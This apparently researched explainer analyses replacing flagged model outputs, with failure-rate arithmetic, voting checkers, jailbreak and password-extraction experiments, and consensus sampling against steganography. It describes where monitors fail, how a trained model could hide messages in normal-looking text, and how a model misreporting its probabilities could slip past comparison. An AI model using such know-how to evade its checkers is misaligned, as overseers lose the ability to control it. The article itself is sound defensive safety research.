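# Replacing suspicious model outputs with new outputs from the same or a weaker model

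## What happens when a flagged output is replaced

Output replacement is a safeguard for systems built on AI models. One model, the generator, produces an output, such as a reply to a question, a piece of code, or the next command in a longer task. A second component, the checker, examines the output before it takes effect. If the output passes, the system uses it. If the checker flags it as suspicious, the system replaces it with a new one from either the generator or a weaker model that the operators have more reason to trust.

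A checker can be a language model instructed to look for a particular kind of trouble, a small classifier, or an ordinary program such as a software test suite. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives the example of a chatbot company that may pass each reply through a classifier for unsafe text before the user sees it. Such a filter can simply block the reply, whereas replacement still gives the user an answer. Some developers already offer replacement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, if Claude Fable 5.2 declines a request, Anthropic's customers can have it rerun on one of two older models.

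Discarding an output also discards anything hidden in it, including things the checker did not understand. In this way, the step resembles canonicalization, which converts all equivalent items to one standard version so that the choice among them carries no information.

AI control researchers, including Buck Shlegeris, have also proposed and tested replacing flagged outputs from models that they assume to be uncooperative. The *Singapore Consensus* treats research on highly capable systems that may try to undermine the controls on them as a separate field. Most cases in the following sections involve models that make mistakes or that people misuse, so their results need further argument before they can be applied to models that work against their developers.

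### Why a second draw differs from the first

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings less likely tokens have a greater chance of being picked. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that sending the same coding request twice may produce two programs that differ only in a variable name, or two that use entirely different algorithms.

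A resample is a new, independent output from the same model on the same input, so resampling relies on randomness in the model's outputs. According to *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model at temperature zero gives the same reply to the same input, so asking again does not help. In practice, replies can still vary slightly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one prompt about Richard Feynman, run 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. They differed because a server handles a varying number of requests at once, and the size of the batch slightly alters the results of its calculations. But all 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, and the first difference was whether they gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens or New York City. This kind of variation is a poor way to get rid of a bad answer. Users also can't always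 raise the temperature. Anthropic, for example, tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out of their requests.

When the same model is resampled on the same input, the new output is as likely to be bad as the first one was. Resampling will therefore most likely fix a rare failure, but a model that goes wrong on an input nine times in ten will most likely go wrong again.

### The checker's two error rates

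Call an output bad if it is something the operator wants to keep out of use, such as a wrong answer, an insecure program or a dangerous instruction. Let *t* be the share of bad outputs that the checker flags, and *f* the share of good outputs that it flags. A perfect checker would have *t* = 1 and *f* = 0. A flag on a good output is a false positive. (Papers on code generation often use the term for the opposite mistake, a wrong program that the tests accept.)

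Real checkers can be far from perfect. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language models that had judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so in the notation here *t* was about 0.49 and *f* about 0.07.

Test suites for code can do much better, but how much better depends on which model wrote the code. On HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming tasks, Iyengar compared the original tests with a more thorough set, which he treated as the truth. Of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, 1.5% passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's ability and the share of its wrong programs that passed was 0.97. So *t* depends on the generator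 as well as the checker, and an operator who installs a better generator has to measure it again. Iyengar found a remedy for checkers that give a score, though not for pass/fail tests, which is to reset the threshold for each generator. With a fixed threshold, wrong answers from the stronger of two generators passed more often for 16 of 19 scoring models. After he reset the thresholds, this was true for only 9 of the 19.

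### The arithmetic of each replacement

Suppose that the generator's output is bad with probability *b* = 0.02, and that the checker has *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05. Out of 10,000 requests, 200 lead to bad outputs and 9,800 to good ones. The checker flags 160 of the bad outputs and 490 of the good ones, 650 in all. In general the flagged share is

F = bt + (1 − b)f

which comes to 6.5% here. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) has the same expression, in other letters, for the probability that a checker rejects a sample.

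The remaining 40 bad outputs, a share b(1 − t) or 0.4% of all requests, pass unnoticed and go into use no matter what the system does with the flagged ones. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of failure. In its tests, two small models wrote answers, and a first round of checks decided whether to redraw or repair them. Some answers passed those checks, so they were never redrawn or repaired, and then failed the final tests.

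For the 650 flagged outputs the system has three options.

It can return nothing, which is abstention. The 40 missed outputs are then the only bad ones in use, and 650 requests go unanswered.

The system can replace a flagged output with a fallback, which is an output from a different and usually weaker model. If each fallback is bad with probability *w* = 0.001, 650 fallbacks contain less than one bad output on average. The failure rate is then *b*(1 − *t*) + *Fw*, or about 0.41%, where *b* is the fraction of original outputs that are bad, *t* is the fraction of those that are flagged, and *F* is the fraction of all original outputs that are flagged.

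Or it can resample. In the simplest version the system uses the second output without checking it. The 650 new outputs are bad at the generator's usual rate of 2%, which adds 13 bad ones to the 40, and the failure rate is b(1 − t) + Fb, or 0.53%. A more careful system checks the new output too, and goes on drawing until one passes. The first round lets through a share b(1 − t) of bad outputs and sends a share F back for another draw. The second round lets through F times as much as the first, the third F² times as much, and so on. The sum of that series is

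b(1 − t) / (1 − F)

or about 0.43%. Iyengar proved the matching result for right answers, with a limit on the number of draws. Under a limit of N draws, a share F^N of requests ends with no accepted output at all. With F at 6.5% and three draws, that is about 3 requests in 10,000.

At these numbers, the choice of replacement hardly matters. Combined with the checker, all three options reduce the failure rate from 2% to between 0.40% and 0.53%, and nearly all the remaining failures are bad outputs that the checker didn't flag. A better checker would help more than a better replacement, because raising *t* from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the 0.4% of outputs that are bad and unflagged.

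If the generator always produces bad outputs (*b* = 1), the checker flags 80% of them and misses 20%. Replacing the flagged outputs with unchecked resamples leaves the failure rate at 100%, because the resamples are bad too. Checking the resamples does not help either, because every output that passes is still bad. The system draws five outputs on average to find one that the checker misses. The fallback cuts the failure rate to about 20%, because the 80% of requests that the checker flags get an answer from a model with a much lower rate of bad outputs.

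| What happens to a flagged output | b = 2% | b = 50% | b = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked resample | 0.53% | 31.3% | 100% |
| Resamples until one passes | 0.43% | 17.4% | 100% |
| Fallback with w = 0.1% | 0.41% | 10.0% | 20.1% |
| Nothing returned | 0.40%, with 6.5% unanswered | 10.0%, with 42.5% unanswered | 20%, with 80% unanswered |

The second row rises so steeply because a larger share of the answers that pass the checker are wrong when the generator is weaker. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this from Bayes' theorem for a checker that never rejects a right answer.

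### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume that *b* is the same for every request and that separate draws on one request are independent. They also assume that *t*, *f* and *w* are constant across requests, including those the checker has flagged. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, and for resampling the deviations can be large.

Resampling gains nothing if the same 2% average over 10,000 requests comes from 200 requests on which the generator is always bad, while it is always good on the rest. The checker still raises 650 flags, but the 200 requests yield bad outputs however often the system draws, so the failure rate stays at 2%. The fallback still gives 0.41%, because its formula depends only on the average of *b*. The rate at which an unchecked resample goes wrong in the flagged cases depends on the square of *b*, which is larger on average when *b* is spread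 unevenly across requests. A flag is evidence that the request is difficult, and on a difficult request the second draw is more likely to be bad than the average would suggest.

Real models are somewhere between the two extremes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per mathematics problem and found many problems that a model solved only rarely. Iyengar calculated how this unevenness affects repeated tries by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that solved an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of problems. With the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

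A far stronger model shows a similar pattern. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers, and it got a step wrong 4.9% of the time on average. The researchers predicted from that average that 44.8% of chains would be correct without resampling, and 51 of 100 were, so the average worked fairly well for single draws. But the rate of wrong samples varied sharply between points in a chain, and a model with one fixed error rate did not fit the repeated samples. An operator therefore cannot tell how much resampling will help from the generator's overall error rate alone, and needs to take several draws on each of a set of requests. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) also warns that changing the random seed between draws is not enough to make them independent, because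 they all face the same difficulty and may share the same systematic error.

Checkers' mistakes also cluster on particular tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well language models write programs that check the work of AI agents. Some of those programs reject everything on their task, right or wrong, and they account for 87.9% to 96.0% of all false rejections, depending on the model and the way of counting. Resampling until an output passes would never end on such a task. With a 5% false positive rate spread evenly, hardly any request would get three false positives in a row, but if the same rate came from a checker that rejects everything on 5% of requests, those requests would never get an answer. A resampling system therefore needs a limit on the number of draws and, in practice, a fallback or abstention when it reaches that limit.

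The fallback also has a weak point in *w*, because different models often fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's data, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies, had a correlation of 0.80 across problems, and both models solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. If the flagged requests are the hard ones, a fallback may be bad on them much more often than it is in general. The fallback is safer than a single unchecked resample if it is bad less often than the generator on the flagged requests. A weaker model may well make plain mistakes on these requests at least as often as the generator. It is more likely to be safer on harmful requests, since it may be unable to do the harmful thing well, but this also needs to be measured on the flagged requests rather than on a general sample.

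### Failure rate, and usefulness or cost

Every case uses two measures. The first is the failure rate, the share of outputs finally used that are bad. With abstention, this rate depends slightly on whether the denominator includes requests that got no answer. In the example with *b* = 0.02, the 40 bad outputs are 0.40% of all requests but 0.43% of the 9,350 requests that got an answer. Resampling until an output passes also gives a failure rate of 0.43%, because under the assumptions above, both systems use only outputs that passed the check.

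The second measure is how replacement affects usefulness, because a system could achieve a low failure rate by never answering. Of the 650 flags in the example, 490 are false positives, so about three in four replacements remove a good output. Resampling does little harm here, because the same capable model writes the new output and 98% of its outputs are good. Falling back to a weaker model can do more harm. Suppose the weaker model gives a satisfactory answer to only 60% of the requests that the generator had handled well. Then 196 of the 490 people affected get a worse answer than they would have had with no checker. That is nearly as many as the 200 who would have received a bad answer without one.

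Abstention lowers the success rate the most. Iyengar examined an AI agent that tried to fix real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with a language model checking its patches. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5% of them without a checker, but only 25.1% when the system withheld every patch that scored below 0.5. The rate fell because the checker also rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. Whether abstention is still worthwhile depends on how much damage a wrong patch does. If solving problems is all that counts, the best policy is to use no checker for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

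Replacing flagged outputs also takes more computation. Zhao and colleagues show that, when attempts are independent, resampling until an output passes takes 1/(1 − F) draws on average. That is 1.07 draws when F is 6.5%, so the redraws add little computation. Checking adds much more. In their tests with GPT-6 Astra, one yes-or-no check used 0.874 times as many tokens as one attempt at the step. At that rate, a system with F at 6.5% uses about twice as many tokens per accepted output as a system with no checker, and most of the extra tokens go to checking outputs that pass. When *b* = 1, an accepted output takes more than nine times as many tokens as a single attempt, even though it is certain to be bad.

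How much work a redraw takes also depends on the task. Generating a second version of a paragraph takes little, but a coding agent may make dozens of tool calls in one attempt. Jiang and colleagues point out that a coding agent's attempts leave side effects in the environment, which has to be reset before the next run.

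## Regenerating an answer until enough checkers approve it

Running a checker several times and counting the votes is one way to improve it. In August 2026, Watts and Sokol presented a method of this kind in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* and called it Repeated Checking with Regeneration (RCR).

The generator writes an answer, and *n* copies of a checker model each vote on it without seeing the other votes. The copies have the same instructions but run at a temperature above zero, so they can disagree. If at least *k* of them approve, the system uses the answer. Otherwise, it discards the answer and samples a new one, repeating until an answer gets *k* approvals.

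### From votes to a failure rate

Suppose that each checker approves a given answer with probability *a*, the answer's approval rate. The chance that at least *k* of *n* checkers approve it is the binomial sum

P(a) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* checkers out of *n*. Voting widens the gap between good and bad answers. If a single checker approves 90% of the time for a good answer and 20% for a bad one, then two approvals out of three come up 97% of the time for the good answer and 10% for the bad one.

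Let *b* again be the share of the generator's answers that are bad, and let a_g and a_b be the average approval rates of good and bad answers. The chance that a newly drawn answer wins enough approvals is

A = b P(a_b) + (1 − b) P(a_g)

and the failure rate among accepted answers is

b P(a_b) / A

This is the earlier formula for resampling until an output passes, with the panel of voters as the checker. For the cost, let *c* be the price of one check divided by the price of generating one answer. Each attempt costs 1 + nc, and an accepted answer takes 1/A attempts on average, so the cost per accepted answer is

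(1 + nc) / A

in multiples of the price of one unchecked answer. This assumes that all *n* checkers always vote. Watts and Sokol note that running them one after another, and stopping when the result is certain, would be cheaper.

### A maths problem and a password

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to find the positive value of *p* for which the two roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by 1. The answer is 7, and the model got it right almost every time. The model was then told firmly, in a scripted reply, that the answer was 5 and was asked to reconsider. In 100 trials, its final answer was wrong 62 times.

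The checkers were also GPT-4o-mini, but they saw only the problem and the final answer, without the misleading reply. Watts and Sokol had 50 checkers vote on each of the 100 answers. The checkers approved the wrong answers in 20.6% of votes and the right ones in 72.9%, and one check cost 0.293 times as much as an answer. The researchers then ran the full system with six checkers until it had accepted 1,000 answers, which took 2,405 attempts. Of the accepted answers, 15.6% were wrong, and each cost 6.61 times as much as an unchecked one.

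The second experiment used a customer service chatbot based on GPT-3.5-turbo, whose instructions contained a password it was not supposed to reveal. One attack prompt made it leak information about the password in 11 of 50 trials (22%). The checkers, also versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, read both the attack and the reply. They approved the leaks in 18.4% of votes and the harmless replies in 95.3%. A check cost 1.41 times as much as a reply, partly because another model had to turn each checker's reasoning into a yes or no. In the full run, the system drew 1,137 replies to get 1,000 accepted ones, of which 32 (3.2%) leaked information.

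The fall from 22% to 3.2% somewhat overstates the effect. The system rejected 137 replies, and all but one were leaks. Another 32 leaks passed, so the chatbot leaked in 168 of its 1,137 replies during the run, or 14.8%. The 22% came from an earlier sample of 50, which was small enough for chance to explain the difference.

Both experiments also use old, weak models and repeat a single prompt, which keeps *b* constant, as the formulas assume. Watts and Sokol present the experiments as a proof of concept. In the maths experiment, keeping the model's first answer would have worked better than RCR.

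### The stated threshold does not fit the results

Watts and Sokol report n = 6 and k = 4 for both runs, where *k* is the number of approvals an answer needs. Their first estimator, which puts the average approval rates into the formulas above, predicted failure rates of 15.5% for the maths problem and 2.2% for the password. But those figures follow from k = 3, and k = 4 gives much lower ones.

| | Formula, 3 approvals of 6 | Formula, 4 approvals of 6 | Observed |
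|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: failure rate | 15.5% | 3.7% | 15.6% |
| Maths: attempts per accepted answer | 2.34 | 3.18 | 2.41 |
| Password: failure rate | 2.2% | 0.35% | 3.2% |
| Password: attempts per accepted answer | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.14 |

In the maths experiment, the system needed 2,405 attempts to get 1,000 accepted answers, which also suggests that it required three approvals per answer. If it had required four, it should have needed about 3,180 attempts.

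A change of definition probably explains the mismatch. The first version of the paper, *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024), used *k* for the number of disapprovals that leads to a new draw. Under that definition, with n = 6 and k = 4, an answer passes with up to three disapprovals, so it needs at least three approvals. The password results are the same in both versions. The 2026 version seems to have switched to counting approvals but kept the old value of *k*.

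So the measured failure rates probably come from a lenient system that accepts a tied vote. Anyone who copies the stated settings would get a stricter system, with fewer failures and more attempts. The mistake seems to be limited to the description of the runs, because the formulas reproduce other figures in the 2026 version when *k* counts approvals. For example, Watts and Sokol estimate that the password system could reach a failure rate of 0.2% at 7.7 times the cost of an unchecked reply, which is exactly what the formulas give for three checkers who must all approve.

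### Why the first estimator is too optimistic

Checkers approve some bad answers more readily than others, and those are the ones that get through. The first estimator doesn't account for this because it assumes all bad answers are equally easy to catch.

The leaks have an average approval rate of 18.4%. If every leak had that rate, 8% of them would get at least three approvals out of six. But the average would also be 18.4% if one leak in five were subtle and had an approval rate of 80%, while the rest had a rate of 3%. Almost all the subtle leaks would then pass, so about 20% of all leaks would get through. The relative difference is larger with a stricter threshold. If all six checkers must approve, 0.004% of leaks get through with equal rates and 5% with unequal ones.

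The second estimator allows for this. It uses a sample of real answers, each checked repeatedly to measure its approval rate a_j, from which P(a_j) is computed. The predicted failure rate is the sum of P(a_j) over the bad answers divided by the sum over all answers. This method needs more data because the sample has to include the different kinds of bad answer in realistic proportions. The estimator predicted failure rates of 17.2% for the maths problem and 4.2% for the password, both a little above the observed rates.

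On the password task, the first estimator's prediction of 2.2% is fairly close to the observed 3.2%, partly by luck. The estimator uses a pass rate of 8% for leaks, but 32 of 168 leaks (19%) passed during the run. The chatbot also leaked less often than in the earlier sample, which partly cancelled out the first error. With the run's leak rate of 14.8%, the first estimator would have predicted 1.4%. The second would have predicted about 2.6%, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate (2.3% to 4.5%).

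### Do failures fall exponentially with cost?

Watts and Sokol's main theoretical claim is that, with well-chosen *n* and *k*, the failure rate falls exponentially as the cost rises. The argument fixes the threshold as a share of the votes, say two thirds, and adds more and more checkers. An answer with an approval rate above two thirds then becomes almost certain to pass. For an answer with a rate *p* below the threshold share β, a standard result called the Chernoff bound limits the chance of passing to

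exp(−n D), where D = β ln(β/p) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − p))

If the threshold lies above the approval rate of every unsafe answer and below that of at least one safe answer, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of checkers, *n*, while the computation required grows only in proportion to *n*. Such a threshold exists only if some safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one, which is the condition in Watts and Sokol's proof.

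The table below applies the formulas to the maths experiment, with a two-thirds threshold throughout. The third column treats all wrong answers as equally easy to catch. The last column differs only in that 1% of the wrong answers have an approval rate of 95%, which is higher than the right answers' 72.9%.

| Approvals needed | Cost | Failure rate, equal approval rates | Failure rate, 1% of wrong answers very convincing |
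|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 4.9 | 18% | 19% |
| 4 of 6 | 8.8 | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| 6 of 9 | 12.0 | 0.74% | 2.7% |
| 8 of 12 | 14.9 | 0.15% | 2.1% |

In the third column, every three extra checkers cut the failure rate to about a fifth of what it was. In the last column, the improvement soon slows, and the failure rate never falls below 1.6% however many checkers vote. A threshold above 72.9% would make things worse, because it would reject the right answers and keep the convincing wrong ones.

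Watts and Sokol report that the condition held in both experiments, but they could check it only on the answers they had sampled. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee it when the number of possible answers is extremely large. The condition is more plausible for the maths problem, where the checkers saw only a final answer and few different ones are likely, than for free text, where a leak could take many forms. Neither experiment tested what happens when the generator, or a person attacking it, searches for bad answers that the checkers would approve, and the condition would be much less safe to assume in that case.

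Even where the condition holds, the system may need many attempts to find the safe answer with the highest approval rate, because the generator may rarely write it. That answer may also be unhelpful. As the threshold rises, the accepted answers come closer to whatever the checkers approve most often. For the password chatbot, this could well be a flat refusal, since the checkers' instructions include a refusal as an example of an acceptable reply. The failure rate does not measure this loss of usefulness.

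Watts and Sokol also estimate the cost of reducing failures to one in a trillion. The first estimator gives about 50 times the price of an unchecked answer for the maths problem and 41 times for the password, and the second gives 109 and 160 times. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. Each run had 1,000 accepted answers, and even if none had been failures, that would only show that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The password estimates also rest on just 11 leaks. If 5% of leaks were of a kind that the checkers always approve, a sample of 11 would more likely than not contain none of them, and the failure rate could not fall below about 1.4%, which is more than ten billion times the estimated one in a trillion.

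### How much extra votes add

Other researchers have measured how often checkers make the same mistake, mostly with models judging fixed sets of answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses, repeating each question with the same model at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the errors of repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Because it was wrong more often than right, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, but its accuracy hardly changed because the five votes were nearly always the same. In RCR, five checkers like these would use five times as much compute as one and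 catch almost nothing more.

Using different models as checkers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. He counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation *r* between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth,

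n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

gives 2.2 for the panel of nine. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Part of this gap may come from the material, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree. But a requirement of unanimous approval from nine different models clearly gives much less protection than the binomial formula suggests.

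Extra votes can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Iyengar proved that, with enough attempts, this happens whenever the votes raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. He tested this by drawing voters at random from the same eight judges as before and taking a majority. On MATH-500, nine votes accepted 53.4% of the wrong answers and 95.5% of the right ones, compared with 50.7% and 93.1% for one vote, so acceptance of wrong answers rose by a slightly larger factor. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers won approval from at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote confirms mistakes that most judges share. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, however, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the system's success rate rose by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts.

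Watts and Sokol's proof allows each answer its own approval rate, so it still holds when checkers share mistakes. But shared mistakes make the proof's condition harder to meet, because a wrong answer that most checkers accept may well have a higher approval rate than every right one. An operator can look for such answers before choosing *n* and *k* by running many checks on a sample of bad answers and seeing whether checkers approve any of them as often as the good ones.

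### Other experiments with regeneration

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used GPT-4.1-mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. A separate call to the model produced each move. A very simple checking program discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and the system drew another. The system then counted the remaining responses as votes and made a move once that move was three votes ahead of every alternative.

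The program could not determine which moves were right, but the flaws it looked for were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, against roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Discarding the long responses hardly changed the average error rate, because they were rare. It mainly reduced the number of steps with two wrong responses in a row. Such repeated errors can cause a wrong move to win the vote.

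If the right move has probability *p* and there is only one alternative, the chance that the right move gets *k* votes ahead first is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, the vote is wrong about once in a billion steps, so a million steps would have about a 0.1% chance of any error. Like RCR, this assumes that no step is unusually difficult, but one step took 18 rounds. The method also works only if the right move is more likely than any wrong one. Watts and Sokol point out that RCR doesn't require this. In the maths experiment, most of the generator's answers were wrong, but RCR still improved the results because the checkers were more likely to approve the right answer than a wrong one.

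Regeneration does less well when something in the conversation keeps pushing the model towards bad answers. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it against seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, drafts an answer piece by piece, and the larger Qwen3-32B checks each piece. When the checker flags a piece, the system goes back to the point before it, inserts a reminder to refuse if the text is harmful, draws 20 new versions from the small model, and keeps the one with the best safety score.

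| Response to a flagged piece | Harmful answers under attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 1% |
| 20 redraws, no reminder | 44% | 6% |
| Reminder and one redraw | 27% | 8% |
| Reminder and 20 redraws | 7% | 10% |
| Immediate refusal | 1% | 73% |

If each redraw had even a 10% chance of being safe, a set of 20 would include a safe one 88% of the time. The modest fall from 65% to 44% suggests that safe versions were often much rarer than that, or that the checker failed to select them. On a second pair of models, redraws without the reminder only reduced harmful answers from 51% to 45%. Redraws with the reminder probably work so much better because the reminder changes the input, which also means they are not resamples in the strict sense. The last row shows that replacement is still useful, because the checker raised so many false positives that refusing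 at every flag would have made the model nearly useless on the harmless test requests, many of which sound dangerous.

Going back a short way also saves computation. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a system that redraws only the latest claim, roughly a sentence, when a safety model flags it. The system took about 7 seconds per request, while generating ten full answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and gave less safe results. The paper also presents a theorem that the output follows the generator's own distribution, restricted to answers that the safety model accepts. These include any harmful answers that the safety model misses.

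The theorem holds if the system redraws the whole answer, but redrawing one claim at a time requires a further assumption. Suppose a model begins half its answers with A and half with B, both harmless, and that 90% of the continuations of A are acceptable but only 10% of those of B. If the system redraws whole answers, 90% of the accepted ones begin with A. If it redraws only the continuation, half of them still begin with B, because the system keeps B and redraws what follows until a continuation is accepted. The two procedures produce the same distribution of answers if every accepted opening has the same chance of an acceptable continuation, which is unlikely when an attack has shaped the beginning of the answer.

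RCR keeps generating answers until one passes, but *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* gives a reason to cap the number of attempts. In its experiments, models had up to 200 attempts at each programming task, with simple tests as the checker and a penalty for each wrong program that passed. Tasks that needed many attempts tended to be harder, and programs that passed on those tasks were more likely to be wrong. The best limit was often below ten attempts, even if computation was free. When a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good, the best limit for some weak models was zero.

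## Accepting only outputs that several models could have produced

Every checker described so far examines the output itself, so a bad output passes if it contains nothing a checker could notice, however many checkers vote on it. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose consensus sampling, a method that doesn't examine the content. It draws an output from one of several models and computes how likely each model was to produce exactly that output. If too few models were likely to produce it, the method usually discards the output and draws again.

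We can calculate how likely a language model was to produce a given text, even one that another model wrote, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token. People can't judge this about their own work. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, remarks that nobody can look at a picture of a cat and tell how likely they would have been to draw exactly that cat.

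### Flaws that inspection cannot reveal

Steganography is hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. Language models suit it well because they use random numbers to choose each token. If a program uses an encrypted message in place of the random numbers, the choice of words still looks random to anyone without the key. A recipient with the key and the same model can recover the numbers from the text and decrypt them. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that no efficient test can tell such text from ordinary output. They also cite proofs that a message can be tied so closely to a text's meaning that nobody can remove it without changing that meaning. For code, they cite Fred Cohen's 1987 work showing that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus.

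These results have limits. Cohen's result concerns all possible programs, and reviewers do find many planted flaws in real ones. Paraphrasing a text often destroys a hidden message, though messages hidden by some methods survive. Still, an operator who relies on inspection cannot know which flaws or messages remain.

Consensus sampling can reject an answer whose content looks normal, because it compares the probabilities that different models give that answer. Suppose someone has trained a model to hide a particular 20-bit message in normal-looking answers. By chance, about one ordinary answer in a million (2²⁰) would decode to that message. The trained model has to concentrate its probability on those answers, so it gives each of them about a million times the probability that an ordinary model would. If consensus sampling compares this model with two ordinary ones that agree with each other,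 it accepts such an answer only about three times in a million.

The comparison works only if the system samples from the stated probabilities. A model that could choose its own random numbers could report ordinary probabilities and still send the message, so the operator's own software has to pick the tokens. Kalai and colleagues exclude models that misreport their probabilities from their analysis.

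### The algorithm

The operator has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are sound, meaning that they very rarely produce unsafe outputs. The algorithm does not need to know which ones. The operator also sets *R*, the largest number of draws. Kalai and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the *k* models gives this output.
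3. Accept the output with probability equal to the mean of the *s* smallest of these probabilities, divided by the mean of all *k*.
4. After a rejection, start again. After *R* rejections, abstain.

An output can be accepted only if at least k − s + 1 models give it a probability above zero. At most k − s models are unsound, so at least one sound model could have written it.

Suppose, for example, that an operator has three models, assumes two of them are sound, and allows up to five draws. The prompt has two harmless possible outputs, A and B, and one unsafe output, U.

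| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.350 | 78.6% |
| B | 0.499 | 0.549 | 0.1 | 0.2995 | 0.383 | 78.3% |
| U | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.267 | 0.4% |

An output from a randomly chosen model would be U 27% of the time. Consensus sampling draws U just as often but almost always rejects it. Each draw has a 57.55% chance of being accepted, and the system abstains after five rejections in a row, which happens with probability 0.4245⁵, or about 1.4%. The final output is U about 0.17% of the time. The system needs 1.7 draws on average and must also compute the other models' probabilities for each one.

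Model 3 cannot make these results much worse. If it put all its probability on U, the risk would rise to 0.20% and abstention to 4.0%.

The choice of *s* matters more. With s = 3, the algorithm accepts every draw and returns the output of a random model. With s = 1, it uses only the smallest of the three probabilities, and any one model can force abstention by giving zero probability to everything the others would produce. In the example, s = 1 raises abstention to 33%. It also doubles the risk to 0.34%, because the algorithm accepts fewer good outputs per draw while U's chance per draw stays the same.

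### Proof of the risk bound

Write m(y) for the mean of the *s* smallest probabilities of an output *y*, and M(y) for the mean of all *k*. Because the algorithm picks a model at random, it draws *y* with probability M(y). It then accepts *y* with probability m(y)/M(y). The chance that a given draw produces *y* and the algorithm accepts it is therefore

M(y) × m(y)/M(y) = m(y)

The sum of m(y) over all unsafe outputs is the chance that one draw produces an accepted unsafe output. With at most *R* draws, the chance of accepting an unsafe output is at most *R* times that sum.

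Now take the *s* safest models, the ones least likely to produce an unsafe output. For any single output, the mean of the *s* smallest probabilities can't be larger than the mean over these *s* models, or over any other *s*. Adding up over the unsafe outputs gives

risk ≤ R × (mean risk of the *s* safest models)

Risk here means the failure rate on one prompt, with abstentions counted in the denominator. In the example, the bound is 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%, and the actual risk is lower because the algorithm usually stops after one or two draws.

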